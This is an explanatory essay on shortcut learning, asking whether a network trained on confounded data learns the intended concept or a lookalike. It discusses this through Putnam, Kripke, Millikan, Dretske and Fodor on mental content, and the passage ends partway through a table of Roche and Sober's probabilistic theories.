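# Whether a neural network trained on confounded data learns the intended concept or a lookalike

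## The question and a worked example

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from labelled examples. To build a program that recognises cows, someone collects photographs and labels each one "cow" or "no cow". The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps that bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. Nobody writes the rule down. The trainer gets weights that work on the examples and hopes they also work on other photographs.

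If every cow in a training set stands on grass, and no other picture contains grass, then a network that responds to grass matches the labels as well as one that responds to cows. Computer scientists have mostly treated which of the two a trained network will use as an empirical question. Since the 1970s, philosophers have worked on the related question of what makes a thought be about one thing rather than something else that would have prompted it just as well.

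An *input* is whatever the network receives, here the pixel values of one photograph. A *label* is the answer that goes with an input in the training set, and the *labeller* is the person or process that supplies it. A *feature* is a property of inputs that might bear on the label, such as colour, shape or the presence of grass. In learning theory, a *concept* is a rule that gives yes or no for every possible input, and its *extension* is the set of inputs that get a yes.

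The *target concept* is the one the trainer wants the network to learn. A *lookalike concept* is a different concept that fits all the same training examples. Data are *fully confounded* when the target always goes together with some other feature, and *partly confounded* when it mostly does. A *separating example* is an input on which the target and the lookalike give different answers, such as a cow on a beach when the target is "cow" and the lookalike is "grass". Grass is a *shortcut* if the network relies on it because it works on the training data, and then fails on the beach.

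### Four rules that fit perfectly

Suppose a trainer wants a neural network to detect squares in pictures that each show one object, either a square or a circle, and either red or blue. The training set happens to contain only red squares, labeled "yes", and blue circles, labeled "no".

| Rule | Red square (label: yes) | Blue circle (label: no) | Blue square (no label) | Red circle (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
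| Shape: "square" | yes | no | yes | no |
| Colour: "red" | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both: "red and square" | yes | no | no | no |
| Either: "red or square" | yes | no | yes | yes |

All four rules score 100 per cent on the training set. They are the only ones that do, because the two unlabelled cells can each be yes or no, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. In general, if *n* cells are unlabelled, 2^*n* labellings agree with every training example. Adding a thousand more red squares does not change *n*. If size is a third two-valued feature that also lines up with the label, the grid has eight cells, six of them unlabelled, and 64 rules fit the training set perfectly.

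*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its experiments with a larger grid of three colours, three shapes and three sizes, where each cell can have one of three labels. The training images come only from the diagonal, where the first colour goes with the first shape and the first size, and so on. So only 3 of the 27 cells have labels, and the other 24 could be labelled in 3^24 ways, or about 282 billion.

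These numbers are less alarming than they look. Every training set leaves most possible inputs unlabelled, so every learner needs a preference for some rules over others (an *inductive bias*) to generalise beyond its examples. Most of the 282 billion labellings assign arbitrary answers cell by cell, and a preference for simple rules rules them out. But it does not rule out "red", which is also simple. Confounded data fit at least two short, natural rules, and this preference may well favour the one the trainer did not want.

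A better learner can't solve this problem using the same examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls a training setting *underspecified* when several features would each allow perfect accuracy on the training set, and stresses that a human decides which of those features is the task. A trainer who wants a square detector and one who wants a red detector could supply the same pictures with the same labels. Any network trained on them will give at least one trainer wrong answers on blue squares and red circles. Something besides the examples has to determine which feature the network learns, whether a built-in bias, earlier training on other data or further information about the task.

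Partly confounded data make the intended concept easier to learn, but less so than one might expect. Suppose the training set includes a few red circles labelled "no". "Red" and "red or square" then no longer fit the data perfectly, but "red and square" still does, and only a blue square labelled "yes" would rule it out. And if the red circles make up one per cent of the set, a network that goes entirely by colour still gets 99 per cent of its training examples right.

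### The basic test

To find out which rule a trained network follows, researchers can test it on the combinations left out of training, here blue squares and red circles, and score its answers once by shape and once by colour. A network that goes by shape scores 100 per cent by shape and 0 by colour, and a network that goes by colour gets the reverse. The rules "red and square" and "red or square" both score 50 per cent on each measure, as random guessing would on average, so telling them apart requires looking at the answers themselves. A network that follows "red and square" answers no to all of these pictures, and one that follows "red or square" answers yes to all of them.

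Researchers often score the whole grid instead of the open cells alone. A pure shape network then gets 50 per cent by colour, because its answers on the two training cells are correct by both shape and colour. Scimeca and colleagues prove the general result that, with *L* classes, a network that is perfect on one feature over the full grid scores exactly 1/*L* on every other feature, so no network can be perfect on two features at once.

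Practitioners usually test a network on a random portion of the data they collected, which they hold back from training. This doesn't show whether the network learned the intended concept or a lookalike, because the held-back portion has the same gaps as the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small demonstration with pictures of stars and moons, where shape, the number of white pixels and position in the frame all predict the label. The network classified new pictures of the same sort easily but dropped to guessing when the stars and moons appeared in new positions, because it had relied on position.

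The test requires somebody to think of colour as a candidate, and somebody to produce red circles and label them correctly by each feature. For some lookalikes, producing or labelling such examples is hard or impossible.

### Three ways in which a lookalike can be indiscriminable

In the mildest case, the target and its lookalike differ often enough in the world, but the training set happens to contain no examples where they do. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. Testing it on scans from new hospitals was enough to expose a problem, because it did surprisingly badly on them. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate for its predictions.

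Larger models still learn coincidences of this sort. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines Tülu3, a family of language models trained on the same example conversations at three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. All three sizes learned accidental regularities in those conversations, the smallest most consistently. For example, they left out the customary "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained the words "Write a Python function".

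In other cases the labeller cannot tell the target from the lookalike. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike. Suppose someone sorting stones by eye tries to label jadeite but unknowingly gives nephrite the same label. The network receives a density reading for each stone, and the two minerals differ in density. Examples that separate them therefore exist, and some are probably already in the training set with the wrong label. The rule "looks like jadeite to this sorter" fits the labels better than "jadeite" does. More stones labelled by the same sorter will also fit that rule, so more data will help only if they come from a better labeller.

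The third possibility is that target and lookalike produce identical inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. Suppose a network has to recognise Judy, and the twins' photographs match pixel for pixel. The network computes a function *f* of its input, so if the input *x* from Judy equals the input *x*′ from Trudy, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′), whatever the network's weights, training method or size. Perfect labels would not help, since they would attach "yes" and "no" to the same input. Only a different kind of input, such as a fingerprint, could separate the twins. But if a freckle changes even one pixel, some function of the input does tell the twins apart, even if no labeller notices the freckle.

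### What the network will do, and what its states are about

The twins also illustrate the difference between two questions. The *behavioural question* is what the network will do on new inputs. We know before training starts that it will treat Judy and Trudy alike. The *question of content* is what the network's internal state is about, and that remains open. If the network learned from photographs of Judy alone and says yes to Trudy, it may have mistaken Trudy for Judy, or its state may stand for "a woman who looks like this", in which case it has made no mistake.

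Content, in this sense, is what a state represents, and it determines when the state is correct or in error. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for a component of the network, such as a neuron or a pattern of activity, and for the property of the input that the component encodes. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* and distinguish it from its content. Researchers can locate a vehicle precisely without knowing whether its content is cats or, in the paper's example, "cat-shaped things".

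The square detector raises the same issue without any identical inputs. Suppose it classifies a red circle as a square. That is an error if its internal state represents squares, but correct if the state represents "red or square". Both descriptions fit every output the network will ever give, so the basic test cannot decide between them. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, the problem of explaining why a state that both Fs and Gs trigger represents F rather than "F or G". Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution is generally accepted. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use it to challenge the current idea that large models converge on a shared picture of reality as they grow. They argue that similar patterns of activity show that models organise their inputs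 in similar ways, but leave open what the patterns represent. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, ask whether humans and AI systems can share concepts. They draw on externalism, the tradition in philosophy on which the meaning of a word or thought depends partly on the world outside the thinker.

Philosophers disagree about what fixes a concept's content. On one view, a concept refers to the kind its samples belonged to, even if no one could have told that kind from its lookalikes. The standard case for this view is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. As *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) retells the story, a planet exactly like ours has another substance, XYZ, in place of H2O. A person here and her double there may have identical internal states, yet she thinks about H2O and her double thinks about XYZ. A rival view is that a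 concept refers to whatever the learner responds to, so a network that gives a positive output for all red things isn't misapplying a concept of squares, because it has no such concept. On theories of function, associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and on Nicholas Shea's version, learning from feedback can give it that function. Other philosophers appeal to later correction, meaning what would count for the learner as having been wrong. Some hold that nothing settles the answer in cases like these.

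The best-known position on the behavioural question is that networks learn the easier of two matching features. When Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on fully confounded images of simple objects, all three relied much more on colour than on shape. Another position is that networks encode both features but use only one for the output, so the unused feature can still be recovered. The two positions can both be true, though one feature may be much easier to recover than the other. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this in *What shapes feature representations?* when shape and colour both predicted the label. The most optimistic position is that large models already trained on broad collections of data tend to learn the intended concept from confounded examples, because they may already have seen blue squares and red circles.

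## The view that a concept is of the kind its samples belonged to

Until the 1970s most philosophers of language assumed that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning determines the word's extension. If both are true, two people in the same psychological state can't use a word with different extensions. Putnam argued in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that they can, and Twin Earth is his main example.

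### Twin Earth and fool's gold

On Twin Earth, where XYZ replaces H2O, some people also speak English and call the liquid in their lakes "water". Nobody could tell the two liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures.

Putnam sets the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told H2O from XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth has the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Readers have to ignore the fact that Oscar's body is mostly water. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" applied only to H2O, as ours does, and that his double's word applied only to XYZ. If so, the two words have different extensions even though the two men are in the same psychological state, so something outside their heads must account for the difference.

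Putnam uses the way people teach words like "water" to answer anyone who objects that the word covered both liquids in 1750 and that chemists narrowed it later. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as the sample, not whatever looks and tastes like it. Two things are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. People can teach or learn the word without knowing which properties those are. The speaker does assume that the glass holds the stuff people usually call water, and will withdraw the definition if it turns out to hold gin.

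Putnam makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "This is water" has two readings:

- For every world *W* and every *x* in *W*, *x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the sample in *W*.
- For every world *W* and every *x* in *W*, *x* is water if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

On the first reading, XYZ would have been water if it had filled our lakes. Putnam thinks speakers intend the second, on which stuff anywhere must be of the same kind as the local sample to count as water, even if it passes every test the speaker knows.

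Saul Kripke reached much the same view independently, in lectures of 1970 that became the book *Naming and Necessity*. His main example is gold. Suppose some peculiarity of the air around gold mines makes gold look yellow when it is really blue. If people discovered this, Kripke says, newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. So a thing can be gold without being yellow. A thing can also have all the familiar marks of gold without being gold, as iron pyrites ("fool's gold") does to an untrained eye. Kripke imagines a "baptism" in which someone declares that gold is the substance found in these items, or at least in almost all of them. The "almost all" allows for a few bits of pyrites in the pile. When chemists later found that gold has the atomic number 79, they discovered what the word had applied to all along, without changing its meaning.

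Putnam argues that Archimedes could have been wrong to call a lump of metal gold even if it passed every test of his day, because the lump would have behaved unlike other gold in some situation. For example, it might have separated into two metals when melted. Archimedes could have watched this happen without knowing any modern chemistry, and would have concluded that the lump might not be gold. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on what Archimedes meant by his word for gold. If he had counted anything yellow and heavy as gold, however it melted, his word would have covered the lump. Putnam allows that we can't be certain how the ancient Greek word was used, though he has no doubt about the modern English one.

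By the same argument, a concept formed only from samples of a lookalike is a concept of the lookalike, however alike the two seem to the learner. Oscar's double is right to call XYZ "water", because his concept is of XYZ. Someone who learned "gold" only from samples of pyrites has a concept of pyrites. A network that learned from photographs of Judy has a state about Judy, and makes an error when it outputs "yes" for her twin, Trudy. Had it learned from matching photographs of Trudy, its state would be about Trudy, even if every weight were the same.

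Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, recounts how Tyler Burge extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts. In the example, Oscar believes that water is wet, and his double believes something else, about a different liquid. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025) that "We're all externalists now." That may be close to true of the general claim that the environment matters, but it leaves open which parts of the environment matter and how.

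The word "only" in the verdict matters because a concept can be acquired without samples. Ball discusses a planet where hydrogen and oxygen are so rare and scattered that they never combine. Its chemists could still work out that the two would form H2O, and so think about a substance they had never encountered. A baptism can also use a description, which can pick out something nobody has encountered, such as the first baby of the next century. Ball concludes that no concept requires a particular causal history. A learner who has met only lookalikes can therefore still acquire the target concept if a theory, a description or another person supplies what the samples do not.

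### How a learner's history fixes the kind

Jesse Prinz tried to say exactly which facts about a learner tie a concept to a kind. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, sets out the proposal. A concept *C* has *X* as its content if two conditions hold:

1. Other things being equal, *X*s cause the learner to apply *C* in all nearby possible worlds where the learner has *C*.
2. An *X* was the "incipient cause" of *C*, the thing that originally gave rise to it.

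The first condition can't exclude XYZ, since XYZ would trigger Oscar's concept as readily as H2O does. The second condition excludes it, because H2O caused Oscar to form the concept. Prinz took the idea from Dretske, who held that a learning period determines what a state represents.

Artiga objects that Prinz's conditions give the first encounter too much weight. Suppose the first such animal someone sees is a caiman, and all the later ones are crocodiles. The concept is then of caimans, and the person misapplies it to crocodiles for life. Prinz answers that at some stage the person acquires a new concept, first caused by a crocodile. But if every new sort of animal caused a new concept, nobody could ever misapply one. If the new concept is acquired only after many crocodiles, the person must suddenly go from misapplying a concept to applying one correctly at one particular crocodile. A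 gradual change of meaning would be more plausible, but Prinz's conditions don't allow one, because being the first cause isn't a matter of degree.

The objection is even stronger for neural networks. Trainers usually shuffle their examples, and the first one moves the weights by a single small step. It would be odd if swapping the first photograph with the thousandth changed what the finished network's states were about. A better option is Gareth Evans's idea, which Cappelen and Dever describe, that a name refers to the *dominant* source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first their use of "Turnip" still refers to the youth, but as they learn more about the newcomer, it gradually comes to refer to him. Because dominance comes in degrees, a few stray caimans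 among the samples needn't matter.

Ruth Millikan's *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) defines a *substance* as anything that a learner can find out about on one occasion and rely on at the next, such as gold, cats or one's friend Xavier. To have a concept of a substance is to be able to recognise it again and so use what one learned before. The concept's extension depends on what this ability is an ability to recognise, which can differ from what the learner is disposed to apply the concept to. As a child, Millikan's mother insisted that her own father was "Uncle Albert". She was wrong by her own standards, because the name still referred to her uncle. Similarly, someone who is learning to ride a bicycle and still falls off has partly learned to ride, rather than fully learned a different activity that includes falling. A two-year-old who calls a lion "kitty" may likewise have a partial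 ability to recognise cats rather than a complete ability to recognise a wider class.

On Millikan's account, a new concept is of the substance the learner was in fact tracking while the ability developed. The general capacity to form such abilities evolved, and the learner's encounters determine which substance a particular concept is of. This avoids Prinz's problem with the first encounter, since an ability can take many encounters to develop.

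This view also leaves a good deal to luck, which Millikan discusses in her final chapter, "Cognitive Luck". No method of recognising a substance is both certain to work and certain to be the one the learner is using, because every method relies on conditions outside the learner. Two children with equally sharp eyes can form concepts of different minerals because one grew up with jadeite and the other with nephrite, both green stones, even though neither did anything better or worse than the other. A third child might meet both minerals and store what she learns about them under one heading. Later views try to solve this problem of mixed samples.

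### One sample belongs to many kinds

In the Twin Earth case, it is clear which kind a sample belongs to because nothing is both H2O and XYZ. But every positive example in the square detector's confounded training set is both red and square, so the samples belonged to more than one kind.

The same difficulty arises for gold. The items in Kripke's pile are gold, but they are also metal, chemical elements and shiny objects, so someone who points to them and says "things of this kind" could mean any of these kinds. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". The speaker has to name the sample *as* gold and not *as* metal, but causal contact with the sample is contact with both. Adding more gold doesn't help, because all of it is metal too. Examples of what the word does not cover can help. A piece of copper labelled "not gold", for instance, rules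 out "metal". But the blue circles in the square detector's training set rule out neither "red" nor "square", because they are neither red nor square.

One answer is that the speaker supplies a category. Putnam says that a "marker" such as *liquid* or *animal*, spoken or understood, accompanies the pointing. Peter Geach had argued earlier that pointing is always ambiguous, so someone naming Nixon must mean "that *man*" and not his nose. Kripke takes no final position on this in *Naming and Necessity*, but he warns that the category may be false of the thing named. Dobbin might turn out not to be a horse, and if Lot had named his guests as men, he would have been wrong, because they were angels. Devitt and Sterelny accept that some description in the namer's mind must work together with the causal link. Ball reports that Sterelny also requires users of a kind term to know something about the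 kind's causal powers and to have some ability to recognise it.

This is probably the right answer for people, but it makes the extension depend partly on what is in the learner's head, which the view originally denied. Even "same liquid" depends on which physical properties count as important, and Putnam says that importance is relative to interests. Chemists normally care about structure, but someone who used XYZ for drinking and washing might reasonably call it water.

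Prinz uses his first condition instead. Artiga quotes him as saying that his concept MONARCH covers monarch butterflies and their mimics, but not butterflies in general, since most butterflies don't trigger it. The incipient cause can then separate monarchs from mimics. Artiga objects that whenever a monarch triggers the concept, a butterfly does too. This objection seems too quick, because the condition is about whether butterflies as such trigger the concept, and a cabbage white doesn't. Artiga's other example, a pattern on the retina that also goes with every use of the concept, is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the two conditions explains why the concept isn't about that pattern.

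Prinz adds a test for whether a concept is of a kind or of an appearance, based on whether the things would still have triggered it if they had looked different. Artiga replies that this test can't determine whether a concept is of monarchs or of insects, since both are natural kinds. He also thinks it gets the explanation backwards, since monarchs would still trigger the concept *because* it is a concept of monarchs. For the square detector, Prinz's first condition would determine the concept from the network's responses. If the network accepts red circles and rejects blue squares, its concept would be of red things, which resolves the ambiguity by giving up the target concept.

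Millikan's theory covers only substances, and her own example of something that is not a substance is "the red square". Studying red squares teaches nothing about other red squares beyond what one could learn about red and about square separately. Gold and cats each have a nature that holds their properties together, which a learner can identify without knowing what it is, but red squares have no such nature. The view that the sample's kind fixes the concept is therefore strongest for jadeite or individual people, and gives little guidance when a trainer wants one of two surface properties that happened to coincide.

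### Concepts borrowed from experts

People also have concepts of things they can't identify. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and thinks of each as a common deciduous tree. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms. He explains this by a *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. The wearers rely on the testers, so "gold" has a definite extension even when used by people who can't test for it. Philosophers call this reliance *deference*.

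Putnam imagines a Twin Earth where the words "elm" and "beech" are switched. His double there has the same vague idea of a tree but means beeches by "elm", so the difference in meaning isn't in the speaker's mind. Putnam tells a similar story about aluminium and molybdenum. Nobody in 1750 could have told H2O from XYZ, whereas metallurgists on both planets can easily tell these two metals apart. Most speakers can't, but that doesn't change which metal their words refer to.

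In Burge's best-known example, a patient thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is a disease of the joints, so his belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because he uses the word as a member of a community whose doctors settle what it covers. If he had been otherwise the same but had grown up where "arthritis" also covered such pains in the thigh, he would have been right.

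Deference answers the qua problem for most speakers, since someone else has settled which kind the word refers to. But Putnam notes that how a person uses a word can keep us from giving it its standard extension. Kripke also requires that whoever picks up a name *intend* to use it as the previous speaker did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain of reference.

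### Can labels give a network the target concept?

If a man who can't recognise elms can have the concept ELM, perhaps a network that responds to redness can have the concept SQUARE because its labeller had it. Cappelen and Dever develop a theory that allows this. They think a network's content depends on its history and surroundings, much as a banknote's value depends on how people treat it and not on its fibres. On their view, researchers who search the network's internal computations for its content are looking in the wrong place. Philosophers built their externalist theories around humans, so Cappelen and Dever propose to remove what is peculiar to humans and keep the general pattern.

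Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that rates loan applicants. On Kripke's account, a word has an anchoring event, a chain of speakers and a current user. SmartCredit has never pointed at anything or intended to follow anyone's usage. Cappelen and Dever suggest that its training can play the anchoring role instead. People marked past applicants "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewarded the network for matching those marks, which anchored its output to the property of being high risk.

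They then distinguish two versions of the idea. In the first, the network's output expresses the property that all the training cases with the same label in fact share. In the second, it expresses the property that the labeller intended the label to mark. These properties differ if the labeller makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly marks three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The property that all the marked cases share is something like "high risk, or one of A, B and C", but the intended property is still high risk.

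The two versions also give different results for the square detector. The positive examples are all red as well as square, so the first version faces the qua problem. On the second version, the output means "square" because that is what the trainer meant, and the network makes an error whenever it labels a red circle a square. The second version also implies that two trainers, one who wants squares and one who wants red things, could produce networks with identical weights but different concepts. Anyone who accepts the Twin Earth argument already accepts a similar result about Oscar and his double.

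But the elm case supports this view less than it seems to. Putnam shares the word "elm" with botanists, means to use it as they do, and would accept their correction, whereas a finished classifier with fixed weights does none of this. One could say that the classifier deferred during training, when each label moved its outputs towards the labeller's answers, but on confounded data the labels moved it no more towards "square" than towards "red". If the labeller's intention were enough, a network that had learned nothing and answered at random would also have the concept SQUARE. Some match between response and target seems necessary, and we can't work out from the intention alone how close it must be.

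Cappelen and Dever settle such choices with a principle adapted from Timothy Williamson: prefer the account of content that gives *us*, the interpreters, the most knowledge from the system's outputs. This principle makes content depend on where people use the system. In one of their examples, SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. The number of speculators who apply and what the bank plans to do with the answer help determine whether to read the output as "high risk" or as "a bitcoin speculator, or otherwise high risk".

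The same principle counts against attributing the target concept to the square detector. As long as every object it meets is a red square or a blue circle, its output can be read as "square", and a trainer who cares about shape has reason to prefer that reading. Once red circles and blue squares become common, that reading produces false beliefs, while reading the output as "red" produces knowledge. So the labels could give a colour-driven network the target concept, but Cappelen and Dever's own principle weakens the case for saying so once such examples are common.

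Cappelen and Dever discuss a related worry that a network trained to detect stop signs may instead respond to some complicated property of the pixels, S, that went together with stop signs in the training pictures. A sceptic might drop all talk of content and treat the output only as evidence of a stop sign. Cappelen and Dever answer that success in training gives no good reason to expect S and stop signs to keep occurring together, and they point to tiny changes in an image, invisible to people, that make such networks fail. But these failures are just as much a problem for someone who reads the output as "stop sign" because the labeller meant stop signs, since that reading counts the failures as errors without making them rarer.

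## The view that a concept is of whatever the learner responds to

A concept might instead be of whatever the learner has come to respond to, regardless of where its samples came from or what its labeller meant. Anyone could then investigate the concept by giving the learner new inputs. Fred Dretske developed an influential early version of this view from a definition of information.

### Dretske's definition of information

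Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, treats information as something that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Tracks in the snow carry information about an animal even if nobody sees them. Let *r* be a signal, *s* the thing it is about, and *k* what the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when two conditions hold, where the bar means "given":

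- Pr(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1
- Pr(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. Information therefore can't be false, so Dretske needs something else to explain error.

Setting the threshold below a probability of 1 causes problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a thing is *F* and 0.91 probable that it is *G* would carry both pieces of information. It might not carry the information that the thing is both *F* and *G*, because that probability could be as low as 0.82. Losses would also build up along a chain of signals, even if every link met the threshold. Dretske adds that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. For example, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of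 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

Dretske argues that a gauge can carry information even though it could break, because we work out the relevant probabilities while taking some conditions for granted, such as a working spring inside a voltmeter. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly practical.

The link between signal and source also has to be lawful, and this matters most for confounded data. A thermometer carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading doesn't depend on the other room's temperature. Dretske applies the same idea to a case much like the square detector, in which all the spheres in a collection are plastic by accident. A neural state that depended on a thing's being spherical but not on its being plastic would carry the information that the thing is a sphere but not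 that it is plastic.

On Dretske's theory, a concept can have a definite content even when its training data are fully confounded. If a network's "yes" depends on colour alone, it doesn't signal squareness just because every red thing in training happened to be square. The content is less clear when the confounding has a stable cause. If a factory paints all its squares, and only its squares, red, and we take that policy for granted, the same "yes" does carry the information that an object is square.

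### The water and oxygen test

Dretske distinguishes the information in an experience from the information in a concept. Someone who sees an apple in a bowl receives information about its colour, its size and the orange next to it. The belief that it is an apple contains none of this information. On his account, learning a concept means becoming able to extract one piece of information from many different experiences and discard the rest.

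Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's answers. If the lesson succeeds, some structure in the child's head comes to respond consistently to the information that something is a bird. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief. Dretske compares the structure to blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has used it for dry land by mistake.

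He then raises a difficulty for his own account. Everything a child correctly learns to call "water" contains oxygen, because nothing could be water without it. So every signal that carried the information that something was water also carried the information that it contained oxygen. The account must therefore explain why the child's concept is WATER and not OXYGEN.

Dretske's answer is to test the child on rust or air, which also contain oxygen. The child will not call them water. Every positive example carried information about oxygen, but the properties of the signal that carried this information did not cause the child's response. For Dretske, the properties that do cause the response determine which concept the child has learned.

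This is the same test as scoring a network on separating examples. "Contains oxygen" is the lookalike, and rust and air correspond to the red circles. A child who had learned OXYGEN would apply the word "water" to rust and air. The child's case is easier in one respect, because a child has probably heard that wood, stone and bread aren't water. These also contain oxygen, so they would already have ruled out OXYGEN, whereas the square detector had no negative examples that ruled out "red".

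Passing the test also doesn't show that the child has learned WATER. A child whose rule was "clear liquid" would reject rust and air too, but also accept gin. Each separating example rules out only the lookalikes that give the wrong answer on it. Dretske allows that the child may at first have learned only an approximation to our concept, which later experience refines.

Such a test is impossible when the target and the lookalike produce identical inputs, as the twins Judy and Trudy do. In Dretske's example of the twins Jimmy and Johnny, nobody can see that it is Jimmy coming through the door if it might be Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early.

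Dretske accepts that a concept is of whatever the learner would respond to. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor 1984) reports Dretske's verdict on someone who learned "water" only from XYZ, on a planet that also has H2O. The person's concept is of "H2O or XYZ", because H2O would have prompted it too. Putnam reaches the opposite verdict on Twin Earth, where the samples alone decide what the concept is of. By Dretske's reasoning, a network trained on photographs of Judy has a concept of "Judy or Trudy" and makes no mistake when it responds to Trudy.

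A further difficulty arises when neither of two features can occur without the other, such as having three sides and having three angles in a polygon. Dretske identifies the content of a concept with the most specific information that the state carries. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, points out that when two properties guarantee each other, information about either one includes information about the other. Neither is then the most specific, so Dretske's definition implies that the state can't represent either of them. No experiment could show which property the learner responds to, since no possible polygon has only one of them.

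### The disjunction problem and the learning period

A theory based only on a learner's responses has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose that dogs and distant foxes both cause a certain state in a learner. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the learner mistakes the foxes for dogs. But if dogs cause 95 out of 100 occurrences of the state and distant foxes cause the other 5, the state correlates better with "dog or distant fox" than with "dog". If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents "dog or distant fox", and the learner has not made a mistake about the foxes.

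If a concept is of whatever the learner responds to, then anything that triggers a state is part of what that state represents, so no state could ever be in error. Fodor presents this as the disjunction problem.

Dretske's solution is that only the learning period determines content. While the child is learning, the teacher makes sure the state correlates with dogs. After that, if anything other than a dog triggers the state, the resulting belief is false. Fodor calls this "ingenious but hopeless" and raises two main objections.

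His quicker objection is that nothing in principle marks the end of learning. People don't practice using a word until a certain day and then start using it in earnest. He doubts that anyone could define the learning period precisely enough to support the distinction between true and false.

Fodor considers his other objection more serious, and it applies even if learning ends when a whistle blows. Suppose the learner saw only dogs before the whistle and made no mistakes, but afterwards a distant fox triggers the state. The fox would also have triggered the state if it had appeared before the whistle. Dretske can't dismiss this as merely hypothetical, because his theory depends on what would have happened, as his verdict on XYZ shows. So the training established a link with "dog or distant fox", and the theory still can't count the response to the fox as a mistake.

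Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner about the fox. Fodor thinks this gives up the theory, because content would then depend on what the teacher intended to reward. The theory was supposed to explain how thoughts and intentions have content without assuming that anything already has it.

The objection about the end of learning is much weaker for a network with fixed weights, because training stops at a known step and no later input changes the network. It is less clear that this step is important enough to separate truth from error, since the trainer decides when to stop and may resume a year later. Networks also make many errors during training, so for much of that time their outputs don't carry the information that Dretske requires. He would have to say which part of training counts.

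The objection about the unseen lookalike still holds, and researchers can test it in a network. A researcher who has saved the weights from just before the last training step can test that version on a red circle. One step changes the weights very little, so if the finished network confidently outputs "yes" for red circles, the earlier version will almost always have done so too. Training therefore established a link with red things, or with "red or square", and ending the training does not turn it into a link with squares.

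The reply about the teacher looks stronger for some networks. If a program draws the pictures and labels them by shape, its code determines how it would have labelled a red circle, regardless of anyone's intention. Fodor could answer that somebody wrote the program in order to label squares. The reply also fails when the labeller can't see the difference, as with the sorter who would have accepted nephrite as jadeite.

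Cohen describes an objection by Barry Loewer that applies to any learner trained on images. A child could learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, so that each use in the learning period carried information about pictures of aardvarks. The child's word would still seem to mean aardvarks, but Dretske's account implies that it means pictures of aardvarks. By the same reasoning, an image classifier would have a concept of photographs of cows rather than cows.

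### Theories that use only probabilities

Dretske may have chosen the wrong probability. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine a large family of theories on which a state's content depends only on the probabilities that connect the state with its possible causes. They ask whether any of these theories can solve both the disjunction problem and what they call the *distality problem*. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which causes a belief, so a theory also has to explain why the belief is about the dog and not the pattern.

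*B* means that the state occurs, and *X* means that a dog is present. Roche and Sober start with eight theories, two of which are equivalent.

| The state represents *X* if and only if ... | Can handle the disjunction problem | Can handle the distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| *X* is certain given *B* | no | no |
| *B* is certain given *X* | yes | no |
| *X* and *B* each make the other more probable | yes | no |
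| *X* is more probable given *B* than any rival is | no | yes |
| *B* is more probable given *X* than given any rival | yes | no |
| *B* raises the probability of *X* more than that of any rival | yes | no |
| *X* raises the probability of *B* more than any rival does | yes | no |

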